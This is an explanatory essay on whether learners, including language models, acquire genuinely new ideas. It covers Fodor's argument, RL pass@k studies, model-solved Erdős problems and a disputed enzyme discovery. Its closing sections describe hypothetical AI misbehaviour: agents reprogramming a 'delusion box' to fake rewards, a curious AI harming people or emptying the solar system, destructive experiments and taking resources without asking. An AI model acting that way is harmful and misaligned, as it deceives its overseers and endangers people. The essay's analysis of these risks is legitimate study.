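Against the agent at lever C, the second program prints 1, 0, 1, 0. The agent begins with even odds, so the program prints a 1 first. The agent then expects another 1, so the program prints a 0, which returns the agent to even odds. The alternating lever is therefore this agent's worst case, and every machine learner has its own. Giving the agent more hypotheses only changes which series defeats it. Giving it a rule for inventing hypotheses has the same effect, because an agent that follows such a rule is still a program.

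### Ideas a learner has and ideas it could build

Perfors accepts Fodor's point that learning never adds to what a learner can represent, but calls it "true but trivial". She compares a learner to an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. It can produce *The Tempest*, but not a painting by Vermeer or a poem in Russian. The learner's *latent* hypothesis space corresponds to everything the typewriter could produce. Its *explicit* space, the hypotheses it is considering, corresponds to the pages typed so far. A learner can test only its explicit hypotheses, just as people can read or edit only pages that exist.

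On this account, Fodor was right that a learner can't test a hypothesis before it has one. But the learner builds the hypothesis before testing it, from simpler parts that need not be concepts, as a typist produces text by pressing keys.

Perfors also argues that it makes no sense to ask for more than this. If a process that adds hypotheses to the latent space follows rules, those rules already determine what it can add, so the additions were latent in a larger space. If it follows no rules, the new hypotheses appear arbitrarily, and few people would call that learning. The proof that every machine predictor has a worst case supports her argument, since it also applies to machines that revise their own hypothesis spaces.

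Still, calling an idea latent is not very informative. A typewriter with 40 keys can produce about 10⁸⁰ different lines of 50 characters, and Shakespeare's achievement was to find good ones. The agent at lever C has a different problem, because both of its hypotheses are explicit and it has no parts from which to build a third.

The psychologist Susan Carey tried to show that children do become able to express ideas they could not express before. Young children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, and they can also represent very small sets of objects. In her account, which she calls bootstrapping, children match the first few words to small sets. They then notice that each word stands for one more object than the word before, and extend this pattern to the rest of the list. The resulting number concepts, she argues, go beyond those the children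 started with.

The philosopher Georges Rey replied in 2014, along Fodor's lines, that a child who can draw this analogy must already be able to express the number concepts it leads to. Bootstrapping would then make concepts available for use without adding to what the child could in principle express. Carey answered that in this sense even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would agree that babies possess every concept they will ever have, because nobody denies that those concepts are possible results of their development. Rule and Piantadosi think she is right, but note that she doesn't specify which analogies a child could draw, and that computer models of learning to count fix a space of possible outcomes in advance. Rey seems to be right that bootstrapping doesn't enlarge the latent space of concepts a child could in principle express, though Carey seems to be right that it gives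 children new concepts they can use.

Rule and Piantadosi treat learning as a search through possible programs. Some very simple systems can carry out any computation. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares with eight rules for changing each square according to its own colour and its neighbours'. If the human mind also has this ability, and concepts are computations, then learning can't expand the range of concepts the mind can express. Concepts can also have parts that are not concepts, just as a letter on a screen is made of bits, not simpler letters. So the failure to define "carburetor" in other words doesn't show that the concept is primitive or innate.

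Limited memory gives a learner more room to gain ideas it didn't already have. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, for example, can't form a thought with six parts. But if it first builds two groups of three and names each, it can form the thought by combining the two names. Every actual learner has such limits, though Fodor dismissed them as theoretically uninteresting. Naming groups, or "chunking", seems to be the best example of a learner using a rational process to reach an idea it couldn't form before.

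A name can also turn a description into a concept. Rule and Piantadosi report Daniel Weiskopf's proposal about someone who eats a sandwich without having the concept of a sandwich. She can think of it as "the thing I had for lunch" and coin a symbol for things of that kind. She can then think about sandwiches that nobody has had for lunch. This resembles the change İnan describes, in which an inostensible concept such as "whoever broke the window" becomes ostensible.

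The more radical part of Rule and Piantadosi's proposal is to make having a concept a matter of degree. If T is the number of bits needed to specify a concept, and R is the number that the learner must still get from outside, then

degree of possession = T − R

They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. A typist using an ordinary word processor has to supply nearly all of them. If the program had an unlabelled button for each of the book's 19 chapters, the typist would only have to supply their order, which takes 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, the order would take about 52,400 bits. (The paper gives 36,316 because it uses natural logarithms, which don't measure information in bits.) All three programs can produce the same texts, but they contain very different amounts of *The Hobbit*.

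For a Bayesian learner, R depends on a hypothesis's current probability. Alternation is about 20 bits away from an agent that initially gives it one chance in a million, and 0.07 bits away after 14 pulls. It is infinitely far away from the agent with only two coins. The measure captures the contrast between the two agents well, but it also treats becoming surer of an idea as acquiring it. When C does behave like a coin and the agent grows confident that C favours 1s, the hypothesis that C favours 0s becomes less probable. By this measure the agent now possesses that hypothesis less, although it can represent it as well as before. Fodor could fairly say that the agent has still changed only its beliefs, not its concepts.

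### Making room for a new hypothesis

Ordinary Bayesian learners need a complete list of hypotheses from the start. In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" version with a catch-all hypothesis covering every account nobody has thought of yet. A new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, and the learner then checks it against the evidence already collected.

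Suppose the agent at lever C reserves 1% of its probability for the catch-all, and after ten pulls somebody suggests that the digits alternate. If this hypothesis receives half of the reserve, the ten digits already seen make it about 855 times as probable as the two coin hypotheses together.

Scientists also use old evidence to judge new theories. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Astronomers had known about the shift long before Einstein developed general relativity, but it still counted as strong evidence for his theory. A learner that held every hypothesis from the start would never need to go back to old evidence like this, because it would have scored relativity on each observation as it arrived.

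Economists have studied a similar problem, which they call growing awareness. In the "reverse Bayesianism" of Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions. If the agent is 90% sure that C favours 1s and then gives alternation a 10% chance, its probabilities for the two coins change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.09.

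These theories describe how to make room for a new hypothesis, but not where it comes from or how probable it should be. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so the agent can't calculate how much it would learn by looking for an alternative. Rewards for information gain also fail when the agent thinks of a new hypothesis. In the last example, entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.891 bits, so an agent rewarded for lowering it would lose 0.42 bits by thinking of alternation. If the reward is KL divergence, it is infinite, because the new hypothesis previously had a probability of zero. The agent would gain just as much by inventing a ridiculous hypothesis.

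The agent could at least infer from its excess surprise that its list lacks the right account of C, though not what that account is. If C were one of the two coins, an agent that knew which one would average 0.469 bits of surprise per pull. The alternating digits average 1.74 bits under either coin.

### Learning by reasoning alone

The boy in the *Meno* worked out the side of the larger square by reasoning about squares he could already see. An ideal Bayesian could not learn anything that way. According to probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.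 Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Information gain is a poor reward for reasoning. An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability of 1 to "83 divides 8,051" before trying any division, so it gains no information by finding the factor. It would also gain none from proving a theorem or working out what a scientific theory predicts, although people often learn a lot this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner that does learn in this way. They treat its probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day, a slow mechanical process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

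Suppose a reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader could buy a share each day, and once the process had proved the theorem, every further share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. A logical inductor must therefore raise its price. It also can't let its beliefs swing back and forth forever. The agent at the alternating lever prices "C favours 1s" at 50 cents after each 0 and at 90 cents after each 1, so a trader could buy after each 0, sell after each 1 and make 40 cents every two pulls.

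Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard, and that any logical inductor learns to anticipate proofs. They imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and that takes much longer to run on larger inputs. The inductor eventually learns the pattern. After that, by day n, it assigns a high probability to the statement that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if checking that case would take centuries. They compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. Where the inductor finds no pattern, it relies on frequencies. For example, it would give a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7, provided that such digits are hard to predict.

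Fodor would point out that every statement the inductor will consider belongs to its language from the start. But the program they construct considers more traders each day, so new strategies for spotting patterns enter its calculations, much as Perfors's hypotheses move from the latent space to the explicit one. The program is far too inefficient to use, though, and the guarantees apply only in the long run. The program also doesn't choose what to think about, so an agent that wanted mathematical knowledge would still need a way to decide which problem to work on next.

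### What can be new to the learner?

When the agent at lever B becomes certain of the digit, it enters a state of knowledge it has never been in. Fodor would accept this, but the state is new only in the way that 20 degrees is new when a thermostat first heats a room to that temperature. The designer had already listed both possible answers.

A learner achieves more when it forms a hypothesis or works out a consequence that is new to it. Fodor's argument leaves both possible, since it shows only that the learner must have been able to build the idea. Both also depend on the learner's limits. Solomonoff's learner already holds every computable hypothesis, and a perfect Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so these ideal learners have less to discover than any real one.

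A learner can't learn an idea that it could never build from its parts by its own rules, although somebody could install the idea, as a designer might add a third hypothesis about lever C. The learner may still be able to look for the idea using a description, such as "whatever produces these digits". An agent that can represent such a description has a reason to keep looking when all its hypotheses predict badly.

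## Do language models gain new knowledge, or recall what training gave them?

When a language model answers a hard question, it may have worked the answer out or learned it in training, and the answer looks the same either way. Socrates explained the slave boy's success at geometry as recollection from an earlier life. Recollection is a more plausible explanation for a language model, because it has already been trained on a large part of what people have written.

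### Two stages of training

In pretraining, developers give a neural network passages from a large collection of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues any text with something likely to follow. After a mathematics problem, it may write a correct solution, a wrong one or an unrelated remark.

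Many developers then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Code earns the reward if it passes a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. Developers don't show the model how to solve the problems. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with a similarly simple reward, and many researchers expected this kind of training to lead language models to new ways of reasoning.

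Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts this stage with what it learned in pretraining. It then learns only from the attempts it generates. Suppose it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In eight attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used in their training runs, it has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 0.8%. When all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward of 0, and training has no success to reinforce.

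### What a model can produce, and what it usually does

Researchers separate these two things with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

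| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 49% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is about four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the ninth.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the reinforcement-trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one of the sets, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures gave similar results,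 although the starting models in those tests had already had some further training. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can sometimes get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model answered 25 of these questions correctly, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with valid reasoning for 23. So luck explains little of the base model's success on these questions. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

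They also conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. In a set of competition problems, the base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions that the trained model had written. This second comparison covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about where reasoning comes from. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k they tested, but the new ability came from the stronger model.

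### Gains beyond the base model

Other researchers report the opposite. *ProRL* (2025), from a team at NVIDIA, describes training a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its starting model failed however many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, produced a gain beyond the base model.

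Both findings could be correct, because the experiments differ in ways that ought to matter. Suppose a problem takes two difficult steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. But if the model first trains on easier problems that need only one of the steps, and becomes 50% reliable at each step, it will solve the harder problem a quarter of the time. A researcher who gave the base model 256 attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing it succeed and would probably conclude that training had created a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once.

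The subject matter could have a similar effect. Pretraining text contains a lot of school and competition mathematics, so a base model already solves such problems correctly fairly often, and training on them mostly makes correct solutions more frequent. Unusual puzzles leave more room for improvement. Longer training may also help, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether enough of it would eventually let a model surpass its base model. In their experiments, allowing 32 attempts per problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end.

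What a model "can ever produce" depends on how its answers are sampled. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, picking tokens at random would eventually yield a correct solution. In their main tests, however, they sampled at each step only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that needed one of the excluded tokens could never appear, however large k was. So pass@k measures what a model can reach with a given budget and sampling method, but it can't establish exactly what the model gained from pretraining.

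### Does reliability count as knowledge?

A student who writes down 50 answers, one of them correct, and can't tell which one it is doesn't know the answer. A base model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt is in roughly the same position. In pass@k, the checker picks out the correct attempt. This supplies −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits, of the sort of outside help that Rule and Piantadosi's measure counts. If training raises the chance of success to 90%, the checker has to supply only 0.15 bits.

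Reinforcement learning can therefore give a model knowledge it lacked, even if Yue and colleagues are right that it adds no new reasoning. It also partly meets Nagel's test, since the model keeps certain habits because they led to correct answers. It doesn't fully meet the test because the reward depends on the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as good reasoning. Training can also remove knowledge, as it did with problem B in the example.

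In this kind of training, the person who wrote the problem already had the answer, or at least a set of tests for it, though the model may not have seen the answer before.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both difficult and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

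OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved two problems. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which don't count towards its score. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
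|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three extra solutions each cost more than $300, so Astra needed a bigger budget for them, not just another try. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

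Bloom decided which problems were worth solving, and each model received an exact statement in Lean, so it never had to work out what to ask. Training gave the models no finished proofs of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published training cutoff among the tested models is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. The models did learn mathematical methods in training, and the agents could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch AI leaves it to mathematicians to judge how far the five solutions go beyond those methods.

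The checker accepted a proof only if it established exactly the original statement from permitted assumptions, so a false success is very unlikely. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model could have the right idea for a problem and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it needed a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

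Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced results from an internal version of Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said in its press release that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Combining other people's ideas in a new way is a real achievement, but a smaller one than solving a problem on which the field had been stuck.

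The amount of searching behind the ten results is also unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to mean $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. Without that number, we can't tell whether the model solved most of the problems it tried or only a small fraction.

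In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with more than 700 papers written by an unreleased model. Epoch AI credits this release with solving many of the 68 problems on its list at once, and by 29 October the total solved from all sources had reached 17. Many of the papers come with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest, which readers depend on specialists to check. In February OpenAI had also written, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for a smaller set of research problems.

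Now that the solutions are public, they may enter the training data of later models. A model that disproves problem 74 next year might be recalling Astra's counterexample, even if its transcript looks much like Astra's. Astra doesn't remember the disproof. A model's connections stay fixed while people use it, so it has to find a solution again each time it solves a problem, and Epoch AI paid for six separate solutions to problem 74. Astra's solutions are recorded in the transcripts and the Lean files. A model learns them, in the sense that training teaches a model anything, only if a developer later trains it on them.

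The questioner can also help a model without stating any mathematics. In September, Willison quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. The people running the models can infer from the rumour that the problem may be within reach, and choosing where to search is a large part of research.

### An enzyme in a virus

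Biology has no equivalent of Lean, which made the sources of a discovery in September 2026 much harder to separate. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

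Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over some 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents picked out roughly 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed that a reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria sat beside a long row of repeated sequences. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. The enzyme, the repeats and a partner gene make up a system that Anthropic named ART.

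Part of this was already public. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), a 2021 paper on one of these viruses had identified the enzyme and suggested an associated RNA, but hadn't described the repeats or the partner gene. If so, Claude's contribution was to notice features that had been in a published genome for five years.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the find was new. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he says he discovered the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated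 RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

Mestre told CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model in training, or the search may have relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

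Some evidence suggests that Claude did spot the repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues link the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Infobae describes a test in which the researchers asked seven models to describe the system from the same sequences. With the DNA pasted into the question, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of its attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. If the models had only remembered that these viruses carry repeats, the amount of DNA they read should have mattered less. Something in training may still have made the repeats seem worth reporting. The test also comes from the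 company whose claim is in dispute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

Human direction of the work is easier to document. The researchers chose the family of enzymes and the databases, and people reviewed the agents' reports. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out on his lab's website that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London nonetheless sees a real change, because the model had to judge for itself what was interesting.

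Verification is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic's first experiments indicate that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The agent checked for novelty by searching the literature, which could not have turned up an unpublished dissertation. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast.

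A result can be new to the model that finds it or new to everyone. If Mestre's account of his research and Anthropic's account of its training data are both right, the Copenhagen team knew about ART first and Claude still found it independently, so it was new to Claude but not to everyone. Astra's solution to problem 74 was new to everyone, as far as anybody knows, though its methods may have been familiar. The published evidence can't establish how much of either result came from training, but it makes pure recall of a finished answer very unlikely for the Erdős problems and somewhat unlikely for the enzyme.

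### Finding things out on request

An agent can also learn something without having learning as its goal. The KL agent earns no reward for pulling lever B a second time, but a language model being trained on checkable answers earns 1 for a correct answer whether it is solving the problem for the first time or the thousandth. Any knowledge the model gains is a means to answering correctly.

Epoch AI's agents were likewise carrying out an assigned task. The agent that found the repeats had more freedom, since it decided what to pursue and then looked more closely, as a curious biologist would. But it had been told to look for interesting new enzymes, so it was also following instructions. An agent would give better evidence of a wish to know if it had the dull job of sorting the same sequences by length and fell behind because it stopped to count the repeats.

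## What goes wrong when an agent's goal is to know?

An agent that kept stopping to count repeats would waste some of its owner's time, but a powerful agent with a goal of knowing could do much more damage. Its one advantage is that, unlike agents with most other goals, it would have little reason to deceive itself. Ring and Orseau argued this in their 2011 comparison of four kinds of agent, using an imaginary device called the delusion box.

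### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box that converts what the world sends into what the agent observes. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. By reprogramming it, the agent can make itself see anything it likes, whatever is actually happening in the world. Ring and Orseau consider this realistic because a capable agent will control its immediate surroundings and so will probably be able to tamper with its own sensors.

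The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If r = 0.5, this threshold is about 67%.

The goal-seeking agent earns utility when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box will work is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as an endless row of 0s.

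The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from such tricks. Suppose the box stands between the agent and lever B, and the agent programs it to show a 1 every time. The agent will then see a 1 whether B's real digit is 0 or 1, so seeing it leaves the probability of each digit at one half. A more elaborate program doesn't help, because the agent wrote it and can work out what it will show. Faked observations can at most rule out worlds that have no delusion box. To find out which of the remaining worlds it is in, the agent has to let real observations through.

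Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it, and their argument is about a version of the agent that already knows how the world will respond to its actions. They expect a learning agent to behave the same way. The agent must also have discovered the box and know that it controls the box. Their worlds contain no chance, so the box can't produce real randomness, which would attract an entropy-seeking agent as a noisy television does. The box also changes only observations, whereas a reinforcement learner that read its information gain from a number stored in its memory could increase its reward by tampering with that number, just as the reward-seeking agent does.

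A homeostatic agent that reads its internal quantities from sensors is vulnerable to the box. It can make the energy sensor show 10 forever, so its drive stays at zero while its battery runs down. Treating ignorance as a drive avoids this only if the drive measures uncertainty about hypotheses. If it measures uncertainty about the next observation, the agent will fake a row of 0s, as the prediction-seeker does.

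Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But they judge an agent by whether it behaves as its designers intended, and an agent can do so and still be dangerous to everyone else.

### Rewards that come apart from learning

The delusion-box argument assumes that the agent measures its knowledge correctly, but practical systems use proxies for knowledge. The agent at the alternating lever kept collecting reward while learning nothing, but anyone watching could have seen it was stuck. If a proxy matched knowledge throughout training and failed only later, the failure would be much harder to detect.

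In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that training an AI to be curious, as Elon Musk proposed, could give it a different goal. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, but might have learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be wrong about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would make the world harder to understand.

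These are thought experiments, but a similar fault is easy to produce in the lever example. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about what each lever will show next. The agent earns 1 bit by pulling lever B, and would earn the same by smashing it, because a broken lever predictably shows nothing. Pulling lever A, the fair coin, earns nothing, so the agent can earn A's bit only by smashing it. An agent rewarded for finding out B's digit would have no reason to smash either lever.

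A setpoint doesn't prevent this failure, since the faulty agent is itself homeostatic, with a setpoint of zero uncertainty about its observations. Homeostatic agents have the same trouble with other proxies. A rat, for example, will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. But an engineer can check a thermostat against a second thermometer, whereas checking whether an agent has really learned something requires already knowing the answer or having a way to test it.

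### Experiments that damage their subject

Even an agent that measures its knowledge perfectly may prefer a destructive experiment. Suppose the agent can take lever C apart to see which digit it favours. The agent would gain 1 bit immediately, whereas pulling the lever would provide at most the same bit, spread over many pulls. If the agent discounts the future at all, it will take the lever apart. Nobody can use the lever afterwards, but that doesn't matter to the agent because it has nothing more to learn from it.

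Alexander points out that scientists' interest in fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. Scientists also have other values, and most countries restrict what they may do to animals and people. An agent that valued only knowledge would have no reason of its own to accept such restrictions, and ordinary experimental methods could lead it to cruelty. For instance, it could study what makes people thrive by depriving some people of what they need and comparing them with the rest. Alexander imagines a curious AI making half of humanity suffer as a control group.

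A hungry rat also destroys what it eats, but it stops when it is full and benefits if there is more food tomorrow. A homeostatic agent like this therefore has some reason to look after whatever regularly meets its needs. A knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to look after something it already understands, unless that thing can help answer another question.

### Exploring until something breaks

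Exploration can also destroy an agent. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and studies reward-seeking agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that each eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. The paper proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption).

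One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a possibility untested. Suppose it tries some plan 50 times without benefit and gives up. Some computable world fits everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the 51st attempt would bring maximal reward forever. Giving up there would permanently keep the agent from achieving the best possible value. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world must therefore keep returning to every computable plan, however unpromising, as long as the opportunity recurs.

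If one of those plans has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, then the probability of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000, this is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it stops having opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself.

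The theorem applies to any event an asymptotically optimal agent could bring about, including its own destruction and harm to people. Either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. The result for BayesExp is slightly weaker because BayesExp has to be optimal only on average over time.

These agents explore in order to earn reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an agent whose final goal is knowledge. Orseau and colleagues showed that the KL agent avoids inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more there. But the agent's caution depends on how much it has left to learn. Suppose a dangerous lever E would reveal 1 bit, but has a 50% chance of destroying the agent before it learns anything, and the safe levers still offer 2 bits. Without discounting, the two orders are worth:

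| Order | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| E first, then the safe levers | 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 |
| The safe levers first, then E | 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |

The agent leaves E until last and then pulls it, because by then it has nothing else to learn. A knowledge-seeking agent could therefore behave carefully for years and become reckless as its safe questions ran out.

An agent can avoid these dangers by ceasing to explore. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain one gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent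 is better off choosing the safe action. AIXI can stop exploring for similar reasons. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given how dangerous exploring can be, although it looks like a defect when the aim is to learn.

Homeostatic agents mostly avoid the problem in the same way. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent whose only aim is to keep its own program unchanged, so its setpoint is, in effect, the original program. If it believes, even for a single step, that an action would delete its program, it may never take that action again. It avoids the explorer's risks, but it will then never find out if the action becomes harmless or even necessary for its survival, and it may die of something it could have learned about.

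### Resources, and the people who need them

Lever D never runs out of information, but each further bit roughly quadruples the number of pulls the agent needs. An agent that has pulled it 100 times needs about 105 million pulls in total to gain 10 more bits. It could finish sooner with faster machinery, more energy and fewer interruptions. Physicists want bigger instruments for similar reasons, but they have to persuade somebody to pay for them. An agent that cared only about knowledge would have no reason to ask for what it needed if taking it was easier.

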